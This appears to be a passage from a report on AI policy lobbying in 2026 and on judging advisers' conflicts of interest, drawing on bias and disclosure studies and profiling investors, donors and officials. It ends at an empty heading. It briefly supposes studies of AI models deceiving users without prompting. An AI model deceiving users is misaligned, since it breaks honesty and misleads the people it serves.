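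On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, child safety groups, musicians, unions and conservative populists such as Steve Bannon. AI safety groups also campaigned against it, but many of their allies cared more about deepfakes, children or states' rights than about extinction.

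The contest was less one-sided than the 99 votes to remove the moratorium make it look. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that protected some laws on children and performers, but she withdrew her support the day before the vote. After the compromise collapsed, senators who had favoured the moratorium had little reason to vote for it publicly when it was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

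Safety advocates can claim only part of the credit for this result. Governors and attorneys general, who were defending their own powers, had far more influence over Republican senators than a small advocacy group did. Lobbying by rich companies failed because their request was easy to understand and threatened many other organised interests. Leading the Future launched the following month, and Trump's order against state AI laws followed in December.

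### The June order and the September accord

Industry did better at the White House. Bannon and other Trump allies had asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models, but the order Trump signed in June 2026 made testing voluntary. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal say that earlier plans would have required testing, and that the administration weakened them after companies objected.

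If the two senators are right, company objections changed a specific provision, which is a clearer case of influence than anything in the campaign records. But both are Democrats who want stricter rules, so their account needs support from the drafts and from dated messages between companies and officials. The administration had also opposed binding AI rules since it took office, and might have chosen voluntary testing without any pressure.

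Company lobbying at the time makes their account plausible. The Financial Times, as summarised by PYMNTS, reported that federal rules on releasing new models were among the industry's main lobbying subjects in the first half of 2026. Although testing was voluntary, the government still intervened in the same month, halting the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns.

The White House accord on superintelligence came on 29 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, according to Infobae. Safety advocates had wanted outside audits for years, and the vetoed SB 1047 would have required them. The public alarm that advocates helped create probably made the companies more willing to promise such audits.

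The companies avoided a legal duty, which would have burdened them most. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but an executive who breaks it risks embarrassment or Trump's anger, not a fine. The advocates may have influenced what the companies promised, but the companies and a president who already disliked regulation kept those promises voluntary.

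## Studies of whether financial ties change advice and whether disclosure helps

Spending records show who pays for advice but not whether the money changes it. Researchers in medicine and economics have studied that question for decades, mostly by comparing the conclusions of people with and without financial ties on the same subject.

### Passive smoking

The largest known gap between the conclusions of authors with and without financial ties comes from tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten (13%) of the other 75. The difference remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and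 peer-review status. Three quarters of the articles listed no funding source.

Review authors with tobacco industry ties were about seven times as likely as those without to find no harm. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that they were 88 times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which overstates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities.

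Scientists now know that passive smoking is harmful, so these numbers show how often each group was wrong. Suppose an official in 1990 thought there was a 50% chance that passive smoking was harmful, then read a review that found no harm. If the review's author had industry ties, by Bayes' rule the official should have lowered that estimate to no less than 48%, even assuming that such authors never reported harm where there was none. If the author had no ties, the estimate could have fallen to about 12%. Few studies of bias allow this calculation, because the truth is usually still in dispute.

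Tobacco money also went to publishers. Kennedy and Bero (1999) examined 272 newspaper and magazine articles on passive smoking and found that 62% described the research as controversial. Magazines that accepted tobacco advertising were more likely to do so. Advertising may have made editors cautious, or tobacco companies may have advertised in magazines that were already sympathetic to them. The same doubt applies to donors and companies that now support newsrooms covering AI.

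### Drug trials

Tobacco companies were defending a product that kills people, so the gap there is probably larger than in most fields. Medicine is a more typical case. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of sponsored studies would report that the product worked and about 67% would reach a favourable conclusion.

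Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Part of the gap may also have an innocent cause, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. But that would not explain why conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies.

Trial quality, as measured by the standard checks, did not explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways sponsors can get a favourable answer: how they frame the question, design the study, analyse the data, select which results to publish and word the conclusions.

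A sponsor of AI research could do the same. A company might carefully test a model for a danger that the model is unlikely to pose. An advocacy group might carefully document deception in a contrived situation that few users would create. An official who checked only whether each test was done properly would miss both problems.

### Central banks and their own policies

Employers, like sponsors, can influence research. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks created money to buy government bonds and other assets, a policy called quantitative easing. Their economists then wrote much of the research on whether the policy worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of the policy in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

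| Average finding | Studies with a central bank author | Studies without one |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in national output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Largest rise in prices | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

Central bank economists who reported larger effects on output also did better in their careers. A result one standard deviation larger was associated with an extra promotion of slightly more than half a rank (a full rank is the step from economist to senior economist). But this estimate is based on 33 cases, and it was no longer statistically significant when Fabo and colleagues included authors with no recorded change of job.

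Weale and Wieladek (2023) objected in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* that a few very large estimates, all from papers with central bank authors, produced most of the gap. They repeated the analysis with methods that give extreme values less weight. For a standard-sized programme, the gap in the largest effect on output shrank by more than half with one method and almost nine tenths with another, and neither remaining gap was significant. The findings on careers and on the more positive language of central bank papers held up.

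Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE*, replied that the extreme estimates came from credible and often widely cited papers, so there was no reason to play them down. They also compared the two groups at 152 points across the range of estimates, from lowest to highest. The central bank estimate was higher at 151 points, though most of the differences were not significant. The direction of the gap therefore seems fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. If a handful of papers account for most of the gap, the average is a poor guide to what a typical central bank economist would report.

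Both sides in the dispute had something at stake. Weale and Wieladek had worked at the Bank of England and had written one of the five papers with the largest effects on output. Fabo and two of the three co-authors were also affiliated with central banks, and their finding was awkward for those institutions. Fabo and colleagues published their data in full, so readers can still use it to judge the dispute.

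Nobody knows which group of economists is closer to the truth. Central bankers may exaggerate the benefits of their policy, but they may also understand it better than academics do.

### Economists with undisclosed posts

*Dangerous interconnectedness* (Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein, 2012) examined 19 prominent academic economists who belonged to two groups proposing financial reforms after the 2008 crisis. Fifteen had worked for banks, funds or other private financial firms, some as founders or directors. Thirteen of the 15 never mentioned these posts in the academic papers from 2005 to 2009 that the researchers checked. Eleven of the 15 had also written for the press, given interviews or testified, and eight of those 11 never mentioned the posts there.

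The study is strong evidence of poor disclosure but almost no evidence on whether the posts changed anyone's views. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein scored each economist from 0% to 100% by how much financial regulation they supported. The 15 with private posts averaged about 29%, and the three who clearly had none averaged about 31%. The two economists with the highest score, 36%, both had private posts. Most of the 19 had signed the same group proposals, which made their scores more similar, but the pattern fits shared training at least as well as it fits financial influence.

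Epstein also coordinated SAFER, a group of economists that wanted stricter rules. SAFER scored 92% on a scale that he and Carrick-Hagenbarth had built partly from its own proposals. They disclosed this role in their article, so readers can see that the low scores of the 19 depend on what he considered a strong reform.

Public embarrassment improved disclosure quickly. The documentary *Inside Job* drew attention to such posts in 2010, and by the following spring ten of the 19 economists had put disclosure statements on their websites. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking*, Conlow (2024) still calls economics an outlier because, unlike medicine and law, it has no rules that ban conflicts of interest or require their disclosure. That is slightly too strong, since the American Economic Association's journals have required authors to disclose relevant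 financial ties since 2012.

### Funders who choose people who already agree

Funded and unfunded researchers can differ in their views even if the money changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers think AI is very dangerous, and a donor funds 20 of those 30. All of the funded researchers would then think AI is very dangerous, compared with 10 of the other 80, or about 13%, a gap as large as the one in the tobacco reviews.

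Fabo and colleagues accept that something similar could explain their results, because economists who believe in government action may prefer to work at central banks. They point to Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders disliked quantitative easing and whose researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did. This suggests pressure from management, though economists who doubted the policy may also have preferred to work at a bank that shared their doubts. Only two of the Bundesbank papers measured output, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

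Some evidence separates the two explanations. The study of judges who took economics courses compared each judge's rulings before and after, and found a change among judges already on the bench. Company documents can also show that a funder controlled the research rather than just finding scientists who agreed with it. *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (Barnes, Glantz and Hammond, 2007) reports that the tobacco company RJ Reynolds came up with a study of smoke exposure in 16 cities and controlled the research throughout. The study grew out of an industry plan to block a federal workplace standard.

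When an official is deciding how far to trust an adviser, whether the adviser's bias is sincere or paid matters less than it seems, because both call for discounting the advice by the same amount. The difference matters more for being fair to the adviser, since someone who held a view before anyone paid for it did not adopt it for money.

Funding people who already hold a view also affects what officials hear overall. The 20 funded researchers in the example have time to write reports and fly to hearings, while the ten who agree with them and the 70 who don't may be busy teaching. An official could meet only honest people and still get a skewed impression of what the field thinks. AI safety donors have this effect when they fund people who already fear AI, and investors have it when they back founders who don't fear it.

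### Financial ties in AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared technology companies with tobacco companies. It found that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The Abdallas' paper is now mainly of historical interest because it came out before ChatGPT and before AI safety donors did much of their spending. It measured how common the ties were, not whether they affected anyone's conclusions. If nearly everyone in a field has such a tie, researchers have few people without one to use as a comparison group.

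Casper and colleagues give a more recent example. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published by 17 researchers in 2024, argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. In October 2024 the researchers added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", but did not name any.

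Leaving out these ties was a fault, because AI rules could affect all of the companies and a legislator might not have known about the ties. But the omission is weak evidence that money led the authors to make their argument, because 12 other authors signed the same text and Casper and colleagues found no undisclosed company ties for them. One of the five authors with ties, Fei-Fei Li of World Labs, also sat on the California panel that later recommended that AI companies make safety disclosures. Casper and colleagues want more regulation than the article did, so they had a reason to look for faults in it, but anyone can check the affiliations they list.

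A study comparing safety researchers' funding with their conclusions would need a question that many people have studied, such as whether AI models deceive users without prompting. Readers who did not know who funded each paper would score its conclusion. The researchers would then compare papers funded by safety donors, AI companies and governments, and check what each author had written before the funding began. Without this check, they would probably find a large gap between the groups' conclusions but be unable to explain it.

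### Experiments on disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a financial tie can make matters worse. Disclosure is the usual remedy for such ties and is meant to let listeners discount the advice.

Cain's dissertation of the same name describes their experiment in detail. It used 147 students and six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers earned more for high guesses were told about this incentive.

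| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, so their guesses rose. The average guess was almost exactly right, but only because students tended to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were further from the truth, and estimators earned less while advisers earned more. Both differences in pay fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

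The students' tendency to guess low made the first experiment hard to interpret, so Cain and colleagues ran another with 261 people. It used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people judged more accurately. Advisers suggested an average of about $204,000 without a conflict, $236,000 with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly after a disclosure, but they still earned less than those who were told nothing.

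Advisers may exaggerate more after a disclosure because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because misleading a listener who has been warned seems more acceptable. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a later study in which participants judged biased advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first. In another study, some advisers toned down their advice because they feared listeners would dismiss it, but more of them exaggerated.

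Listeners discount advice too little partly because a number influences their judgment even when they distrust it. Cain and Moore gave 112 students a figure for the US population that was either 50% too high or 50% too low. Some were told that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer in that direction. The false figures influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. An official who hears that AI has a 25% chance of killing everyone, or that a safety law would cost a trillion dollars, may likewise be influenced by the number even after learning who paid for the estimate.

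Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice, one with prizes worth more than twice as much as the other's. Some advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse die. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of choosers who didn't know about the conflict took it, compared with 81% of those whose adviser had disclosed the conflict. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable about seeming to accuse the adviser of dishonesty.

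### When disclosure helps

People felt less pressure to follow the advice when someone other than the adviser told them privately about the conflict, when they decided in private, and when they had time to think. Officials often decide under all three conditions. For example, a senator who reads about a lobbyist's shares in a newspaper and votes a month later has little reason to worry about offending the lobbyist. The pressure is probably greater on an official who works beside a donor-funded adviser in a small office.

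A second opinion can also help, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that it did so only under nearly perfect conditions. Listeners needed to hear both opinions at once, know which adviser had a conflict, and see that the conflicted advice was biased. In AI policy, listeners would rarely find a second adviser whom both camps accept as neutral.

Other researchers have reported better results from disclosure when advisers had a reputation to protect, when listeners could punish bad advice, or when a profession's norms put clients first. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that these experiments are unrealistic because the advisers often knew their advice was false, and listeners could catch them. In practice, most biased advisers believe what they say, and nobody can quickly prove them wrong. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy)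 reports another coin-jar experiment and concludes that required disclosure can make the problem worse even when advisers care about their reputations, and may be unnecessary when they compete for clients.

Cain and Banker's objection applies strongly to forecasts about AI. If an adviser predicts a catastrophe within ten years, or says that a licensing law will ruin the industry, an official will not find out in time to punish the adviser for being wrong. Reputation is a better safeguard for claims that someone can test within months, such as whether a model can break into a computer.

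These experiments used small sums, and most studied how one listener reacts to one adviser. Disclosure also has benefits they don't measure. People who must disclose a conflict sometimes avoid it or end it. Public records also let outsiders look for patterns, as Barnes and Bero did when they compared reviews by authors with and without industry ties. Officials may learn from this kind of research even if they handle individual disclosures badly.

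### Beliefs, careers and loyalties

Cain and Banker reported no conflicts of interest. But Cain had helped run the experiments they were defending, so his reputation was partly at stake. Researchers disagree about whether such interests belong in the same category as financial ones.

Loewenstein and colleagues count power and status among the personal interests that can conflict with a duty. Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth argued in 2018 that neglecting non-financial interests in medicine is dangerous, because people also bend their judgement to protect a career, a school of thought or a friendship. That year John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski proposed that nutrition scientists disclose their advocacy and strong dietary preferences, such as veganism, when relevant to their research.

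Lisa Bero, who ran the tobacco study with Barnes, took the opposite view with Quinn Grundy in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016). They argued that everyone has beliefs and experiences, so a rule that treats all of them as conflicts would apply to everyone. It would also distract from financial ties, which researchers have repeatedly linked to biased results. A scientist can sell shares or decline a grant but cannot give up a religion or a personal history in the same way. Bero and Grundy feared that such a rule could be used to exclude people because of who they are. They preferred to deal with differences of outlook by using open methods and involving a mix of people.

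On Bero and Grundy's view, the interest that matters in Jacob Coxon's case is the Anthropic shares he gave up, and losing them makes his warning more credible. Someone who counts belonging to a group as an interest would add that he had long been part of the rationalist community, whose members admired him for resigning. The status he gained may have partly made up for the money he lost. That possibility weakens the claim that he spoke entirely against his own interest, though it does not make him insincere.

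An AI safety advocate who decided that the danger was exaggerated might lose a job, a grant, housemates and most of their friends. Opponents of the movement can face similar pressure to keep believing in rapid progress. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen calls preventable deaths caused by slowing AI "a form of murder". A start-up founder who came to favour a pause might find it hard to raise money or hire engineers among people who share that view.

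Bero and Grundy are right that a belief is not a conflict of interest. If it were, both safety advocates who fear AI and optimists who welcome it would be disqualified, leaving officials with few informed advisers. But their definition of a conflict of interest is too narrow if it excludes what a person would lose by changing their mind. Unlike a belief about extinction, a job or a position in a movement is something a person can lose, and outsiders can often find out about it. The career findings from central banks are also weak evidence that such rewards can be associated with particular conclusions.

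The influence of friendship is much harder to measure. Two advocates may share a house and a funder, yet only one of them would lose friends by changing their mind. An official who discounted their advice by a fixed amount would be guessing. Hearing from people in different communities, including some who have left the safety movement or the industry, would at least help officials notice what each community takes for granted.

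## How to assess an advocate's conflict of interest

Studies compare groups of funded and unfunded experts, but an official has to judge one adviser at a time. Medicine has the most developed method for doing this, and most of it applies to AI policy.

### A definition and two tests

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the person's role exists to protect, such as patients' welfare or honest research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to family and friends. The US Institute of Medicine committee behind the definition considered most secondary interests legitimate and objected only when they outweigh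 the primary interest.

By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it changes what the person does. So someone can't rebut a claim of conflict by saying "I would never let money influence me." Pointing out a conflict also doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. The committee preferred to look at circumstances because outsiders can rarely discover a person's motives, and seriously trying to would invade many people's privacy. It also rejected the argument for judging only the decision itself, because the people a decision affects often can't judge it, or can't until the harm is done.

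The committee drew on *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) by Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard. Thompson's later paper, *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), sets out two tests of how severe a conflict is. One test is how likely the secondary interest is to have undue influence, and the other is how serious the resulting harm would be. Each test depends on three factors, which the table applies to AI.

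| Test | Factor | Example of a more severe conflict in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of undue influence | Value of the secondary interest | Most of an adviser's wealth is in one AI company |
| | Length and closeness of the relationship | The adviser sits on the company's board, instead of giving it one paid talk |
| | Discretion | The adviser alone chooses which dangers a model test covers |
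| Seriousness of the harm | Value of the primary interest | The test is meant to prevent deaths |
| | Scope of the consequences | The result decides a national rule |
| | Accountability | Nobody independent reviews the adviser's work |

Thompson's own definition is a little stricter than the committee's. It requires that the risk be substantial and that people have reasonable grounds for believing in it, based on experience with similar cases. Researchers have such experience with drug and tobacco companies. They have much less with AI companies and almost none with foundations that fear AI, so anyone assessing those ties is partly arguing by analogy.

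Some problems that people call conflicts of interest are clashes between two duties. Jason Matheny, for example, had duties to both RAND and the trust that helps oversee Anthropic until he left the trust. The Institute of Medicine's committee would call this a conflict of obligation, because both duties were primary.

### Who owes a duty of impartial judgement

Ministers, agency heads, congressional fellows and members of scientific panels have a duty to judge impartially, because other people act on their judgement and expect it to serve the public or the office. So do evaluators who promise the public an independent test.

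A writer such as Eliezer Yudkowsky has not promised to be impartial. He ought to be honest, but nobody appointed him to weigh the case for AI against the case for stopping it. His royalties from a book about extinction therefore give him a financial interest in the subject but not, in the strict sense, a conflict of interest. The same is true of Marc Andreessen when he writes a manifesto against regulation. A company executive does have a duty, but it is mainly to the company, and the executive's audience knows that.

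An official can reasonably ask a panel member who owns shares in an AI company to sit out a vote. A columnist with a similar interest has no vote, so the official can only find out about the interest, discount any claims that nobody can check, and hear from someone else.

People also move between outside advocacy and government jobs. Ian Hogarth was an investor giving his opinion in April 2023, but by June he was a government official and his investments were a conflict of interest. An outside expert who drafts part of a bill at a senator's request is close to being an insider, since busy staff may treat the draft as if a colleague had written it.

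### A procedure in seven steps

1. Name the person's role at the time and the duty that came with it.
2. List what they could gain or lose. Shares, salaries and grants belong on the list, and so do a spouse's holdings, a likely future job, a donation that someone has promised to their cause, and their standing among colleagues.
3. Take the exact policy they advocate and work out whether it would help or hurt each of those interests. "Regulation" is too vague, because the same company may profit from one rule and suffer under another.
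4. Compare the amount with the person's means. Thompson suggests using the usual income in their profession. Small gifts can also influence people, so a modest sum is a reason for less suspicion, not for none.
5. Find out how much the person decides alone, and whether anyone independent checks the result.
6. Compare what they said before the tie began with what they said afterwards. If they said the same thing, the tie didn't create the opinion, though a funder may have chosen them because of it. If they changed their mind, they may have learned something, so ask what.
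7. Choose a remedy in proportion to the risk. The person can disclose the interest, withdraw from a particular decision (recusal) or sell the asset (divestment). The official can balance the advice with that of someone who has the opposite interest or, in serious cases, exclude the person altogether.

Thompson warns that managing a conflict turns into permitting it unless someone independent monitors it. He also says that exclusion can be partial. A scientist who holds a drug's patent might advise on its dosage without running the trial. Likewise, an AI company's engineer could explain to a panel how a model works, then leave before the panel decides whether it is safe.

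### The same shares, opposite biases

Suppose an adviser owns $10 million of shares in an AI company. One proposal would require licences that the company can easily get but its rivals can't, which would raise the value of the shares by 5%. Another would pause the training of new models, which would lower the value of the shares by 30%.

| Policy | Change in share value | Adviser's gain or loss |
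|---|---|---|
| Licences that burden rivals | +5% | +$500,000 |
| Pause on new models | −30% | −$3,000,000 |

If this adviser recommends licences, an official should suspect that the shares influenced the advice. The shares make a recommendation to pause more credible, because the adviser would lose money from a pause. A critic who says only that the adviser "has a stake in AI regulation" leaves out which policies would benefit the adviser.

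The answer can change if one policy might lead to another. If licensing has a probability p of leading to a pause, the adviser's expected gain from licensing, as a fraction of the shares' value, is 0.05(1 − p) − 0.30p. The adviser therefore expects to gain only if p is below one in seven. An investor who thinks a pause is more likely than that has a financial reason to oppose even licences that would hurt competitors.

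The adviser's power also matters. If their testimony raises the chance of licensing by one percentage point, it is worth $5,000 to them on average, but if they are the official who decides, their decision is worth the full $500,000. This is why the law is stricter about an official's shares than a witness's.

Nobody knows the true percentages. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so researchers can now see how the price moves after announcements from Congress or the White House. But the shares rose 17% on their first day and fell nearly 16% over the next three sessions (Bourgi, *Elon Musk didn't sell a single share in SpaceX's record $85.7B IPO*). With swings that large, it would be hard to detect a 5% effect from a single announcement.

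### Donors who own part of Anthropic

As a private donor, Dustin Moskovitz has a duty to his foundation's charitable purposes, but he doesn't owe the public an impartial view of AI. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* says that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which could have been worth over $7 billion at its May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the foundation holds all the shares and that they bring "no personal benefit".

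That answers the charge that he is enriching himself, but he still has a weaker interest, because a richer foundation can pay for more of what he believes in. If a pause cut the shares' value by 30%, as in the example above, the foundation could lose more than $2 billion. So when groups he funds ask for a pause, they are asking for a policy that could reduce their funder's assets. The financial reason for scepticism is stronger when they support a milder rule that would help Anthropic.

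Jaan Tallinn has a larger and more personal stake. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, citing Forbes, reports that he put about $60 million into Anthropic and owns an estimated 1.15% of it, worth $15.6 billion at the IPO price. That is roughly three quarters of his fortune, so the answer to the fourth step of the procedure is clear. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cautions that his exact holding is not public.

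Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care", and that this plan had failed (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). He has also acknowledged the contradiction in spreading a technology he fears. He came to fear AI before he invested in it. He was sceptical until a four-hour meeting with Yudkowsky in March 2009, 12 years before he led Anthropic's first large investment round.

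At the illustrative rates, a pause would now cost Tallinn about $4.7 billion, while licences that hurt Anthropic's rivals would earn him almost $800 million. His support for a pause therefore goes against his financial interest. He had less money to lose in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published its pause letter and Anthropic was worth a small fraction of what it is now. If he argued for rules written around Anthropic's existing practices, an official should treat his advice with much more caution.

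### Holden Karnofsky and the founders' promised donations

Holden Karnofsky had a conflict of interest in the strict sense while he was helping to lead Open Philanthropy. He had a duty to direct charitable money well and wide discretion over how to do it. His wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company's value could depend on what the foundation's grantees said about AI. Each of Anthropic's seven founders now owns more than $20 billion of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

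Karnofsky has disclosed in writing that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed on the grant page that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. In 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, Karnofsky published his reasons for working on AI risk, so Anthropic shares can't have been his original motive.

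Disclosing a conflict of that size was not enough. He should have withdrawn from decisions about grants that could affect either company. Open Philanthropy has a written policy on conflicts in recommending grants, but outsiders can't learn from it which grants a particular person stayed out of. Publishing a list of those grants would settle much of the argument.

Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and he still worked there in November 2026, according to Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires*. His conflict of interest is now simpler to assess, because an official can treat his advice as coming from the company.

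The founders' pledges to give away shares also give other people a financial interest in Anthropic. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. If each founder's shares are worth $20 billion, the pledges total $112 billion, and a 30% fall in the share price would reduce that by about $34 billion. A safety group that hopes for some of this money has reason to avoid offending the founders and to dislike a pause. Anthropic's wealth may therefore make such groups gentler with the company, rather than more alarmist as some critics expect.

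Anthropic's founders have plenty of discretion. An oversight trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders join them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The trust deserves only partial credit in the fifth step because the people it restrains can remove it.

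### Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Coxon

Dan Hendrycks, whose group's political arm sponsored SB 1047, also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. The bill's yearly outside audits might have brought a testing company business, so his shares gave him a financial interest in its passage.

When opponents raised this in July 2024, Hendrycks said he worked on AI safety out of principle. He gave up his shares, stayed on as an unpaid adviser, and challenged the venture capitalists opposing the bill to divest too. Divesting was the right remedy, and he did it before the legislature's final vote, but it would have been better to do it before his organisation sponsored the bill. He had published research on AI safety for years before starting the company, so the shares are unlikely to explain his views.

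The venture capitalists had a much larger interest in defeating the bill than Hendrycks had in passing it, and they didn't take up his challenge. As private investors they had no duty to, but the comparison makes his stake seem a poor reason to believe their account of the bill over his.

Jacob Coxon had a financial reason to stay quiet. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he left the company after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

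Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A warning about Anthropic alone might have raised their value, but he accused both companies and suggested that a temporary ban might be needed, which would probably lower it. His advice therefore goes against his financial interest, though he also benefited from it by gaining status. As a former employee with no public office, he has nothing to recuse himself from, but he owes listeners an honest account of his interests, including who helped him.

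### Greg Brockman and David Sacks

Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI, owns part of it and is its president. His household's $25 million gift to Leading the Future supports candidates who oppose strict AI rules, and such rules could lower the value of his shares. His advocacy is consistent with his financial interest, as it is for most executives who fund politics.

Brockman has said that his political giving serves OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit everyone, which he considers bigger than any company. He may well believe it. OpenAI's 2018 charter says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Taken literally, this gives him a conflict of interest in the full sense. More realistically, he is a businessman defending his business. Officials should discount his claims about the cost of regulation as much as a safety group's claims about the danger of not regulating.

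David Sacks's case was more serious because he held public office. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, while he advised President Trump on AI. He probably stood to gain financially from light regulation, since many of the companies were start-ups and new rules would have been expensive for them. He had wide discretion over policies that affected the whole industry, and the White House, where he worked, approved his arrangements.

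Sacks's spokeswoman called the accusation false. She said that he had followed the rules for part-time officials, had sold the kinds of AI holdings that ethics officials told him to sell, and had lost money by serving. The White House waivers described what he kept as too small, relative to his wealth, to affect his integrity. That may be true of each investment, but it is doubtful for several hundred taken together, because a single policy could change the value of all of them. Selling them, or leaving decisions about AI regulation to someone else, would have been a more convincing remedy. He had opposed much government regulation of technology long before taking the job, so the investments may have influenced his judgement less than his critics think.

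By October 2026 the press was calling Sacks a former adviser. He no longer has a duty to the public to be impartial, and his attacks on Anthropic are now those of an investor with stakes in other AI companies.

### Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic

Rishi Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, two years after he set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister. At the time, former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which published its advice in *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

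The committee found that Sunak had made no decision specific to Anthropic and had never met the company alone, though its chief executive attended his meeting with AI leaders in May 2023. It concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, but it worried that a former prime minister might appear to give Anthropic unfair access to government. The committee said that for two years after leaving office he must not lobby the British government for the company, start contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government work. He also had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics.

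Sunak replied that the role was internal, that he would not advise on British policy, and that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife. He also said that Anthropic approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. Giving the money away removes most of his personal gain, though supporting his own charity still helps his reputation somewhat.

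Sunak's job at Anthropic is weak evidence that self-interest shaped the 2023 summit and institute, because he would have had to foresee an offer that came much later. Every minister knows that a large industry may one day offer them work, but that is a reason to stay on good terms with all its big companies, not to favour Anthropic. The job is more relevant to judging what he says about AI now.

He left office in July 2024, so the two-year limits expired in July 2026. The ban on using confidential government information has no end date, and he may not lobby for pay while he is a member of Parliament. The committee could publish advice but could not punish anyone who ignored it, and the government closed it soon after this case.

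### What the rules require

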